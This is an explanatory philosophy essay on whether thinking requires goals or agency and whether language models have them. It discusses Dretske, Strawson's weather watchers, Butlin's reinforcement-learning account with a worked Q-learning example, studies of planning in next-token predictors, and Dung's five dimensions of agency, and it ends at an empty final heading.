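# Does thinking require agency and goals, and do large language models have them?

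## Why might thinking require agency or goals?

Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Philosophers disagree about whether these systems think. Some arguments concern consciousness, and others concern whether words can mean anything to a system without senses. A third kind starts from agency, the capacity to act rather than merely produce outputs. Some philosophers of mind hold that only a being with goals, or one able to act, can believe or think anything. On this view, it seems easy to conclude that language models don't think, because their basic training teaches them only to continue text.

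The argument has two premises:

1. Anything that thinks has goals or is able to act.
2. Language models have no goals and are not able to act.

It follows that language models do not think. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour aims at and that an observer can use to judge its success. A desire is a state of wanting something, which may require more than having a goal. A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and can guide inference or action. Thinking is having states such as beliefs and judgements and moving between them.

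### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of simple units joined by numerical weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages in making a chatbot. In the first, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how far this prediction was from the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. Training on trillions of words produces a base model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting a token and appending it. Millière and Buckner call the base model "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine" because it cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

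In post-training, developers make the base model usable by training it on prompts paired with good responses, then pushing it towards the responses that people rank highest. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes the usual method for the second step. Human evaluators score outputs, and a second network learns to imitate their scores. Training then adjusts the model's weights to increase the score this network gives, called the reward, rather than to reduce prediction error as in pretraining.

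The premise about language models is therefore much more plausible for base models than for ChatGPT. But the training history doesn't settle whether even base models have goals. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. The training objective shapes the system but doesn't completely describe what it does. So someone who denies that a base model has goals needs to explain what goals are, as well as describe how the model was trained.

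### Three readings of the requirement

The premise that thinking requires agency or goals can mean at least three things. It can mean that a thinker must have goals or desires (the goal claim), or that it must be able to act (the action claim). Some philosophers mean that a thinker must rationally control its own thinking, guiding its reasoning by which considerations support which conclusions (the control claim).

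Acting, having goals, and controlling one's thinking can each occur without the others. People with total paralysis still want things, and *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) counts them as incapacitated agents. A bird looking for food has a goal and acts on it without, so far as anyone knows, reviewing its reasoning. A daydreamer thinks without directing their thoughts. The distinction matters for language models because different evidence is relevant to each ability. A model's lack of a body bears on whether it can act, but hardly at all on whether it has goals. Its odd mistakes in reasoning may bear on whether it controls its thinking, but they are little evidence about whether it can act or has goals.

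### Dretske on behaviour that thought governs

The American philosopher Fred Dretske worked out one of the tightest links between thought and action. On Dretske's theory, action just is behaviour that thought governs. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reconstructs the theory as three conditions. An output of type B is an action when:

- internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment;
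- the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state;
- it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some and finds them palatable. This reward strengthens the connection between the visual state and pecking. It does so because the state occurs when red pellets are present. If the state had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would not have been rewarded. From then on, the bird uses the state as an indicator of red pellets. Dretske is willing to say that the bird thinks, or believes, that red pellets are in front of it, and that the pecking is an action because the belief causes it by virtue of what the belief is about.

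Belief and action thus develop together, through the same episode of learning. A visual state that correlated with red pellets but guided no behavior would carry information about them without being a thought about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Dretske also held that a creature's desires determine which states of affairs drive its reward-based learning, so the bird learns about pellets because it wants food.

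The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to requiring learning, because evolution or design could connect the environment, the inner state and the behaviour just as well. Butlin's first answer, which he admits is unsatisfying, is that without the requirement thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

Butlin argues that Dretske's theory, which seems to support the premise about thinking, sets too low a standard for agency. Butlin points out that AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets all three of the theory's conditions even though it pursues no goal. Some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation.

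The same reasoning seems to apply to a base model, which also learns to produce particular outputs when its internal states correlate with particular features of its input. If so, a base model both thinks and acts by Dretske's conditions, and the argument's premise about language models is false. If we instead tighten the conditions for action, as Butlin does, but keep Dretske's account of belief, then AlexNet's panda state is still a belief even though AlexNet is not an agent, and the argument's premise about thinking is false. Neither philosopher draws this conclusion. Butlin is writing about agency, and Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske's own earlier book mentions learning in artificial neural networks.

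### The functional argument

A more general argument starts from what beliefs and desires do, and it applies however a belief came about. *Desire* (Pettit 1998) describes an account on which the role of desire is to combine with belief to produce action, whatever the desire feels like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the action-based theory the most widely held theory of desire. In its usual form, the theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about.

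Robert Stalnaker states the argument clearly in *Inquiry* (1984). A man who leaves his umbrella at home presumably believes that it will not rain if he wants to stay dry, but he may well believe that it will if he wants to get soaked. His behaviour alone doesn't determine what he believes or what he wants, so Stalnaker defines belief and desire together. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

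Under these definitions, a being without desires has no particular beliefs. If it wants nothing, no way of acting would satisfy its desires better than any other, whatever the world were like, so every candidate belief fits its behaviour equally well. The goal claim follows, at least if goals include desires. The action claim follows too, because the definitions refer only to dispositions to act.

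The strength of this argument depends on its definitions, and both are open to dispute. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) list Stalnaker and Dretske among many philosophers who treat desire as essentially a motivational state, and complain that the view is "rarely defended in detail". The main rival view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, is that to desire something is to see it in a positive light. Someone who defined desire that way could still tie belief to desire, but this would no longer tie belief to action.

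The definition of belief is also open to doubt. Hunter's *The Nature of Believing* rejects the whole standard picture of beliefs as inner representations that combine with desires to cause action. A milder objection is that beliefs do more than guide action. They also lead to further beliefs and make some events surprising. A functional definition could mention these effects and leave out desire, in which case a being that wanted nothing might still have definite beliefs. Defenders of the functional argument will reply that if a network of states never affects what the being does, it could equally well be about many different subjects. This reply has some force against an isolated system, but less against one whose states also depend in a regular way on its surroundings.

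### The weather watchers

The standard counterexample to the action claim comes from the British philosopher Galen Strawson (quoted in Atheist Ethicist, *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018). Strawson imagines a race of intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they conceive of an objective world in space. They hope for sun and expect rain, but their bodies cannot produce behaviour of any kind, and they are "not even disposed to behave in any way".

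If such creatures are possible, thinking does not require the ability to act, and the definitions of belief and desire in *Inquiry* are both wrong. A functionalist might reply that the watchers are disposed to act, since they would go and find the sun if they had legs. Against this, Milligan reports and endorses Strawson's rule that what triggers a thing's disposition cannot include turning it into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would now be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would do so if someone had assembled it into a person. By the same rule, a base model does not have dispositions to act now just because developers could turn it into an agent.

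Milligan adds more ordinary examples. I may want a friend's theory about a distant planet to be true, for the friend's sake, without being disposed to do anything about it. Such cases count against a definition that ties each desire to its own set of actions. But the person with the desire is an agent in every other respect, so only a case like the weather watchers tests the broader idea that a being with beliefs and desires must be able to act on some of them.

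Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, whose 2017 paper the same post discusses, deny that the watchers have desires. On their account, someone can desire an outcome only if they haven't ruled out every action of their own as a means to it, so a creature that cannot act has no desires. The blog's author thinks the watchers might have desires, but that nobody would ever have a reason to attribute any to them. That seems right about the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the watchers could have desires.

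But anyone who denies that the weather watchers have desires, while granting that they have beliefs, must accept thinkers who want nothing at all, which is a stronger result than Strawson's. To avoid that result, they have to deny the beliefs too, and then they are relying on the functional argument and have not been persuaded by Strawson's example.

Strawson describes the watchers as thinking and constantly wanting things, but never acting. Strictly speaking, they have no goals, because goals are what behaviour aims at and they do not behave. But someone who holds that thought requires goals can instead claim that it requires desire, and nothing in the story counts against that.

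Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, takes the thought experiment a step further. Strawson thinks desire has an internal connection to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley asks why these should be any more essential to desire than action is, and imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers" who can no longer feel either. They still set standards for the weather ("let it be sunny") and note whether it meets them, but they don't mind either way. They could not lose belief and still want things, because wanting something to be the case requires a conception of things being the case. Roughley adds that belief arguably does not depend on wanting in the same way. One could then imagine watchers who form beliefs about the weather but set no standards for it. Roughley does not describe such watchers, but a counterexample to the claim that thinking requires goals would have to be like them, and if the functional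 argument is right, they are not conceivable.

In *Mental Reality*, Strawson defines a mental being as one capable of experience. He assumes that only mental beings have mental properties and that the machines existing when he wrote had no experience. He presents this as an intuition and does not argue for it. The weather watchers count as mental beings because they have sensations. For readers who share the intuition, whether language models have goals doesn't matter until someone shows that the models experience anything. A reader can still use the weather watchers against the action claim without sharing the intuition. The comparison with language models is loose, though, because the watchers produce nothing while a language model produces text continually, and it is uncertain whether producing text amounts to acting.

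### Rationality, control and association

The best support for the control claim comes from theories of inference. On the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account, as Gottlieb and colleagues present it, inferring a conclusion from a premise involves taking the premise to support the conclusion. Taking is something the thinker does, which is why we can hold people responsible for reasoning badly. If all thinking were like this, every thinker would be a kind of agent, even one that could not act physically.

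Much human thinking does not seem to be under the thinker's control. Strawson argued in 2003 that few mental events are actions. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, summarises the main reason, which is that the results of thinking, such as judgements and creative ideas, are not under intentional control. A person can only set the mind going and prepare to receive what comes. If that is even roughly correct, a strict control requirement would exclude much of what people ordinarily call thought.

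A weaker requirement is that a thinker be rational, whether or not it controls anything. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) use this requirement to argue that ChatGPT does not think. They call a thinker rational if its inferences are mostly correct, in that the beliefs it starts from entail or support the beliefs it ends with. They argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are rational by nature. But ChatGPT does not respond correctly to its evidence, so if it thinks, it is also not rational, which is a contradiction.

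In Gottlieb and colleagues' summary, Stoljar and Zhang deny that ChatGPT would be rational because its starting beliefs would all be about statistical patterns among tokens. It is a fact about words that "Paris" tends to follow "the capital of France is", and drawing a conclusion about a city from that fact confuses words with things. If ChatGPT's conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would be thinking only about tokens. To support the claim that thinkers are rational, Stoljar and Zhang consider a supposed thinker none of whose beliefs ever supported any other. They argue that we would do better to conclude that it is not a thinker than that it is a hopelessly irrational one.

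Goals and action play no part in this argument. A creature that responded correctly to its evidence and wanted nothing would pass the test, and so would the weather watchers. If the argument works, it shows that ChatGPT does not think, but it neither relies on nor supports the premise that thinking requires agency. Stoljar and Zhang do not present their argument as bearing on agency, so this is an inference.

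Gottlieb and colleagues reply that an irrational being still thinks, because it makes incorrect inferences, these are still inferences, and inferring is thinking. A teacher who marks a pupil's deduction wrong still accepts that the pupil deduced something. This is true, but Stoljar and Zhang can accept it, because the pupil gets most inferences right. Their claim concerns a being that *never* gets an inference right, and they can say that such a being isn't inferring at all. The theory of inference that Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend provides a better example for the reply. On this theory, inferring is following formal rules that belong to a mind's architecture, and the rules don't have to be good ones. A mind could have a built-in rule of concluding F from G and "if F then G", and it would then reason badly and systematically.

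In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association, as when thinking of Paris brings France to mind. Associations do not respond to reasons. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that poison, not the fish, was to blame. An association weakens through extinction, in which one item keeps appearing without the other, or through counterconditioning, which gives an item the opposite value, positive or negative.

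Gottlieb and colleagues then consider ways to change a model's behavior. More pretraining looks like extinction. A toy model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after enough training on Wikipedia. Post-training on human scores looks like counterconditioning, because a low score discourages the output. Changing the randomness of the output does not target any particular transition between thoughts.

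Conversation is the hard case for Gottlieb and colleagues, since a user can give a model reasons and watch it change its answer. A model told that 1 goes to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 7 will answer that 4 goes to 9, and they admit that this does not look much like association. They reply that a consideration can be a thinker's own reason only if the thinker believes it, that a model's beliefs are stored in its weights, and that the weights do not change during a conversation. This is the weakest step in the paper, because they count passing judgements as thoughts alongside standing beliefs, and a passing judgement would presumably be found in the model's momentary activity, which changes with every token. A person who hears that the train is cancelled can change plans at once, whether or not the news has reached long-term memory.

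If Gottlieb and colleagues are nonetheless right, purely associative minds would be an example of thought without agency. Thinking by association requires no control, and it is hard to see why it should require a goal, since a mind that drifts from "unscrupulous" to "lawyer" is not trying to get anywhere. Gottlieb and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, because their question is whether models infer. Their thesis is also conditional, since they assume for the sake of argument that a model's states are mental and represent the world. The functional argument applies to this assumption. Its defender can accept their account of how one state leads to another and still ask what makes a given state a thought about Paris in a system that has no desires and does not act. For a base model, the answer depends on whether predicting text could itself be the pursuit of a goal.

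## Can a model trained only to predict text have goals?

The image network AlexNet can perform well or badly because its function is to label images correctly. A heart can also perform its function well or badly, but nobody thinks a heart is an agent. Butlin concludes that agents need goals as well as functions, and he traces the difference to how a system learns.

During training, AlexNet receives an image and assigns a probability to each of its categories. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct category more probable. This is supervised learning, in which every input comes with its correct output. AlexNet's answer doesn't affect which image comes next, so AlexNet cannot learn to give answers based on their consequences.

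In reinforcement learning, a system's output helps determine its next input. Its feedback is a number, called the reward, which doesn't show what the best output would have been. Training aims to maximize the total reward over a whole episode, such as a game. A move that earns no reward immediately may be the only way to reach a position where large rewards are available. Such a move has instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

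On Butlin's account, an entity is an agent if and only if:

- a process that includes learning has led it to respond to particular inputs with particular outputs;
- this process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs change later inputs influences it, and that it functions to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction with an environment.

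Butlin requires the learning itself to be sensitive to instrumental value. A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze makes each move for the sake of later ones, but it didn't learn to do so, so he doesn't count it as an agent. He also generally doesn't count a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because although it learns from rewards, pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next.

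### How learning gives a system a goal

Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, shows how a system can acquire this sensitivity. The system keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. After each action it computes an error:

R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

R is the reward just received. Q(s′,a′) is the system's current estimate of the value of the best action available in its new state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The system then changes Q(s,a) by the error multiplied by a fraction called the step size.

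Suppose γ is 0.9, the step size is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. The system can take a long path or a short one. The long path gives a reward of 0 at its first step and 10 at its second. The short path gives a reward of 1 at its first step and then ends. The system tries each path once per pass.

On the first pass, the first step of the long path has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its value doesn't change. The second step has an error of 10, and its value rises to 5. On the second pass, the first step leads to a state whose best action now has a value of 5, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and its value rises to 2.25.

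| After pass | Long path, first step | Long path, second step | Short path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 0.875 |
| In the limit | 9 | 10 | 1 |

After one pass, the short path has the higher value. After two, the long path's value is higher and stays higher, because the short path's value can never exceed 1. The first step of the long path brings no reward itself, so all its value comes from what follows. If γ were 0, that value would stay at 0 and the system would choose the short path.

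To explain why this gives the system a goal, Butlin starts from a theory in the philosophy of biology that defines a part's function as the effect for which natural selection preserved it. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. Learning from feedback also preserves features because of their effects. Training keeps the weights that make AlexNet label pandas "panda" because they produce correct answers, so producing those answers becomes their function. The theory needs some restriction, because an effect can help something persist without being its function. A hose may go on leaking gas because the fumes poison anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in counting natural selection and learning from feedback among the processes that create functions.

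A goal requires more. The Q-learner uses information about what its outputs lead to, and changes itself in ways that make greater reward more likely. An observer can therefore explain its first step along the long path by how that step contributes to reward over the episode. The goal belongs to the whole system and not to any of its weights, because only the whole system interacts with the environment across an episode. Butlin intends this sense of "goal" to apply to all agents and only agents, not to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

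### Butlin's verdict on base models

A base model learns in much the same way as AlexNet, except that the text itself supplies the correct answers. The loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a training text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. Even if the model gave "Lyon" a higher probability, the input for its next prediction still contains "Paris", a practice called teacher forcing. The model's outputs never change its later training inputs, so there are no later effects to estimate with a term like γQ(s′,a′), which represents the discounted future reward that follows an action.

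Butlin therefore concludes that base models are not agents, and he thinks that the way people use them hides this. When someone asks a base model to continue a prompt, the software adds each new token to the input, so it would now be useful to choose a word for the sake of later words. But the model had no chance to learn to do this during training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, also insist on separating training from generation, but they ask whether such models can learn to plan, not whether they are agents.

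Butlin considers a possible exception. Some translation systems use beam search, which compares several candidate sentences before choosing one. The whole sentence is the output, though, and the system doesn't choose it for its effect on future inputs. A base model might learn to do something similar internally, considering which words could come later before it picks the next one. Butlin says even this would not be agency if its only purpose were to make the next prediction more accurate.

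He does think base models have much of what an agent needs. A model trained on dialogue might predict well how a person would respond to a remark. A chatbot built on it could then act instrumentally, provided it could also evaluate possible future states of the conversation and use those evaluations to choose what to say.

This route to agency matters more in a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), which assumes that agency comes in a range of forms. Butlin argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward through a model of their environment can do something it is reasonable to call acting for reasons. The two-path example suggests why forward search might make this difference. When the Q-learner acts after its second pass, it has only the values of the two actions to go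 on at the start, 2.25 for one and 0.75 for the other. A system with a learned model of the environment can work out when it acts that the long path leads to a reward of 10, worth 9 after discounting, and choose the path because of that.

The premise that thinking requires agency could mean that it requires only minimal agency or that it requires acting for reasons. A simple Q-learner has minimal agency, but if thinking requires acting for reasons, it may have a goal and still not think. If Butlin's 2022 account is right, a base model meets neither requirement, because its training doesn't teach it to select outputs for their consequences.

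### The supervised copy and Swampman

Once the Q-learner has learned to take the long path, an engineer could record its action in each state and use the record to train a second system by supervised learning. The copy would behave exactly like the original. Butlin says the copy would not be an agent, because agency depends on a system's history as well as its current dispositions. The original takes the long path because that path led to the large reward, but the reward explains the copy's behaviour only by explaining where its training data came from.

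A base model resembles this copy. A novelist may mention a muddy boot in the first chapter because it will identify the murderer in the last. A model trained on detective stories learns to mention such boots because they tend to come next in the text. The novelist's instrumental reason helped produce the training data, but on Butlin's account this doesn't give the model an instrumental reason.

Butlin needs history to separate the original from the copy, because testing whether a system adapts doesn't give the same results. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects on the world. A Q-learner that is still learning passes this test, while the copy fails because it would keep taking the long path until someone gave it new labels. But engineers often stop training a reinforcement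 learner and then use it unchanged. Such a system wouldn't adapt either, and Butlin still counts it as an agent. If the test instead concerns what each system would have learned had the world been different from the start, the copy passes too, since the original would have behaved differently and the engineer would have written a different list.

Interpretationists may not accept that. They hold that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them best explains and predicts its behaviour. They have little reason to treat the original and the copy differently, and they may well credit a base model with the goal of predicting text accurately.

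Swampman, an imaginary perfect replica of a living adult human that emerges by chance from a swamp, is a harder case for Butlin because it has no history of learning. Butlin's view implies that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, and he thinks this is correct. His main argument against looking only at how a system presently works is that this makes it hard to distinguish AlexNet from DQN, a 2015 reinforcement learner that reached human-level scores on Atari games. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

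That is a good argument about DQN, but Swampman would reason. It would notice that it was wet and work out how to reach dry land. An account of agency could accept either a history of the right kind or present reasoning about consequences. Butlin would disagree, because he thinks programs that plan with a model supplied by a programmer have too little autonomy to be agents. But no programmer supplied Swampman with anything. If present reasoning can be enough, then a base model's training doesn't settle whether it has goals, and we also need to look at what the trained network does.

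### Whether the objective describes the model

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give two arguments against describing language models only by their training objective. One is that a product's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but became a toy once the manufacturer redesigned it for play and sold it as one. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the manufacturer doesn't seem to have altered the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. They compare language models to Play-Doh, because developers go on to train them to answer questions and give advice.

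This argument doesn't extend to base models, which by definition have had no such further training. A base model used to write stories is more like WD-40. Applied consistently, the argument supports Butlin's view that a new use doesn't give a system a new purpose unless the use also shapes the system.

The other argument does apply to base models. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction doesn't explain why the first can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg. Explaining this requires describing what each model has learned about how words and sentences fit together. They compare this to biology, where describing only competition between genes leaves out how genomes and organisms work.

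Butlin can accept all this, because knowing a lot about baseball isn't the same as wanting or pursuing anything. His argument relies on the narrower point that the model's outputs had no consequences for it to learn from, not on the assumption that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Grzankowski and colleagues obscure this lack of consequences when they describe next-token training as a kind of reinforcement learning. In the simple learner they describe, a successful response becomes more likely next time, whatever situation it leads to. By Butlin's standard, that learner is no different from the one with the slot machines.

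The "redescription fallacy" that Millière and Buckner warn against is a more serious worry, because Butlin infers something about a trained system from how it was trained. The inference is legitimate if agency is partly a matter of history, as he believes. But he also says that base models cannot learn to exploit the effects of their outputs. That is a claim about what the training can produce, and evidence from inside trained models could count against it.

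### Preparing for later words

Training a model to predict the next token can lead it to prepare for later tokens too, because a transformer, the usual kind of language model, can use what it computed at earlier positions to make later predictions. A mistake at position 20 can therefore lead the training algorithm to change the computation at position 10.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two ways a model's earlier computation might help it predict later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something for later use that does not help it predict the next token. In "breadcrumbs", what it computes to predict the next token also happens to help later. To distinguish them, they compared ordinary models with "myopic" ones, which were trained so that errors on later tokens did not affect earlier computation.

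In an artificial task, where the right answer sometimes depended on a calculation from each of the previous ten inputs, ordinary models did the calculations in advance and made small errors, while myopic models did little better than a model that always answered zero. The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that had no access to earlier positions. So most of the benefit of earlier positions came from breadcrumbs, although pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

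Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found another source of apparent foresight. They studied a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model also represents squares that don't affect the next move. This came partly from having to predict later moves, but they estimated that more of it came from the transformer using the same weights at every position. A feature that is useful at one point in a game then tends to appear at other points too, so an internal state that looks like preparation may be a by-product.

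With pre-caching, training does favour a computation for its later effects, which gives parts of the network a function. On Butlin's account, this doesn't give the network a goal, because Butlin's second condition requires interaction with an environment. One could count what each position passes to later positions as an output, and the loss over the whole text as a measure of success, but what is passed is part of the model's internal state. It affects how well the model predicts the text without changing what the text contains.

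Choosing a word to suit a later word looks more like pursuing a goal. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans if an internal representation of a later word causes it to produce both that word and a suitable lead-up. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an" if the word after it is "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when it should, but did so less often when the researchers switched off its internal features for "accountant".

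They ran these interventions on post-trained models, but they also tested how well base models chose the right word. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more often than their post-trained counterparts. The base models did worse at choosing "is" over "are" when the answer to a sum would be one, even though they could work out the sum. Planning over longer stretches was rare. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, changing an internal representation of the rhyme could change the last word, but it didn't reliably make the rest of the line lead up to that word better.

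A model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming may not be choosing the article as a means to the noun. In the training data, "an" is the correct next token, and a model can predict it better by working out which noun the writer intended. This is the kind of looking ahead that Butlin allowed for in his remarks on beam search. Hanna and Ameisen add that if a model wrongly predicts "a" during training, teacher forcing supplies the "an" anyway. They suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when their own poor planning has consequences, as in some reinforcement learning.

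Teacher forcing can even prevent a model from learning to plan. Models trained this way failed a simple planning task designed by Bachmann and Nagarajan. As *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains, the model is given the correct earlier steps of each answer during training, so it can get the later steps right by a shortcut. It then learns too little about the first step, the one that needs planning. The failure isn't universal, since *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on next-token prediction carried a good deal of information about later steps in path-finding tasks. This shows preparation, but the information may not be what causes the model to take those steps.

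A base model that chose its words to make the rest of the text easier to predict would be better evidence of a goal. A system that aimed to predict a whole text accurately could succeed, when generating the text itself, by steering towards something monotonous. Next-token training never favours such steering, because the training text is already fixed. Repetitive output wouldn't be enough to show steering, since continuing a pattern is often the best prediction anyway. The model would have to choose a less likely word now to make later words easier to predict, and none of these experiments found that. They don't overturn Butlin's conclusion about base models, though they do show that the models' internal states are about more than the next token.

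### What happens to AlexNet's beliefs

Butlin (2022) denies that AlexNet and base models are agents, but doesn't deny that they think. When reporting Dretske's view that the bird "believes" there are red pellets in front of it, Butlin keeps the word in quotation marks. Someone who accepts both Butlin's account of agency and Dretske's account of belief still has to credit AlexNet with beliefs.

To avoid that result, they could add a condition to Dretske's account, perhaps that a state is a belief only if it guides behaviour the system has learned for its instrumental value. Base models would then have no beliefs. But this condition makes agency part of the definition of belief, so it couldn't be used to argue that belief requires agency. They would need an independent reason for that claim, such as the functional argument.

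Someone who finds it absurd to say that AlexNet has beliefs might still be unsure about a large base model. AlexNet's panda state leads more or less directly to a label. The "accountant" state in a language model arises from a description of someone's work, activates other states, and affects the choice of a different word. If a belief is a state that represents something and is available to guide inference or action, the case for beliefs is stronger for the language model. That case rests on inference, where the model's lack of goals matters less than it would for action.

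## Is agency a single threshold or several separate abilities?

Butlin's 2022 account sets a single threshold for agency, with the Q-learner on one side and base models on the other. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, instead describes agency along five dimensions, so a system can score high on one and low on another. If Dung is right, anyone who holds that thinking requires agency has to say which part of agency it requires, because language models may have some parts and lack others.

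### The five dimensions

The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbances. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances. Dung follows Dennett's interpretationism about what "aims for" means, so a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it is useful. The system needs no deeper inner state, although Dung thinks the patterns in its behaviour exist objectively.

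A high level of goal-directedness requires what psychologists call goal-directed control, in which a system represents the value of different outcomes and, separately, which actions lead to them. It uses both to calculate the expected value of each action, then takes the action with the highest value. Under habitual control, a system stores a value for each action without representing the outcome that made the action valuable.

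The Q-learner with the two paths is under habitual control. Suppose it has finished learning and values the first step of the long path at 9 and the short path at 1, and the reward at the end of the long path then disappears. The value of the second step falls on the first pass, but the value of the first step starts to fall only on the next one. With the same settings as before, the first step's value after each of the next six passes is 9, 6.75, 4.5, 2.81, 1.69 and 0.98. The system therefore takes the long path six more times before that value drops below 1 and it switches to the short path. A system under goal-directed control could switch as soon as it learned that the reward had gone. Psychologists test for the same difference in animals by training an animal to press a lever for food, making the food unappealing, and seeing whether the animal presses less even before a press has delivered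 any of the unappealing food.

Minimal autonomy is the ability to start behaving without anyone intentionally prompting the behaviour. All animals have it, and so do programs that keep acting in a video game once it is running. High autonomy also requires learning enough to develop behaviour and goals that no designer intended, as cats do over their lives.

Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. A system has none if it only gives information to a person who then acts on it. It has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises and corrects it, and high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring.

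Dung adopts Butlin's minimal condition for planning, which is that the system must have learned to be sensitive to instrumental value. Higher degrees of planning involve coherent plans over longer periods.

The last dimension, intentionality, is the ability to act for reasons. Dung doesn't divide it into minimal and high forms, and gives only humans and perhaps intelligent animals as examples. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them is enough. Butlin requires less. He counts a system as acting for reasons if it searches a model of its environment, an ability Dung classes as goal-directed control. The human brain also calculates the results of possible hand movements, but people cannot reflect on these calculations, and it would be odd to call them a person's reasons.

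### A low threshold with several abilities above it

Dung holds that a system with no goals scores zero on the other abilities too. This is clearest for planning and acting for reasons, because plans and reasons serve goals. It is less clear for autonomy and efficacy, since a robot that chose its movements at random would still start moving by itself and affect its surroundings. Dung accepts this but replies that such behaviour has no systematic purpose and that real independence means pursuing goals of one's own.

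It follows that a system is an agent if and only if it is minimally goal-directed. So Dung's account does include a single threshold. It is low enough for bacteria to pass, and we can infer little about what a system can do from the fact that it passes.

Above the threshold, Dung allows overall comparisons only when one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule has the awkward result that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, does not have more agency overall than a video-game program. On Dung's account, the person lacks efficacy but scores high on everything else, while the program has a little efficacy. Dung could avoid this result by giving some dimensions more weight, but the account contains no weights.

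Dung defends the account by its usefulness, and lists six virtues:

- it is neutral about where an agent came from;
- it allows agents made of different materials;
- it doesn't reduce agency to intelligence, sentience or cognition;
- it stays close to established uses of the word;
- it is definite enough to test;
- it conveys more than a yes or a no.

The third virtue bears most directly on thought, because if bacteria are agents, then being an agent is not enough for thinking. Thinkers might still have to be agents, and the original argument depends on this, but Dung doesn't claim it. Dung also leaves open whether the account describes the nature of agency or is only a convenient way to classify systems. If it is only convenient, a low score doesn't show that a system lacks anything thought requires.

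### Scoring language models

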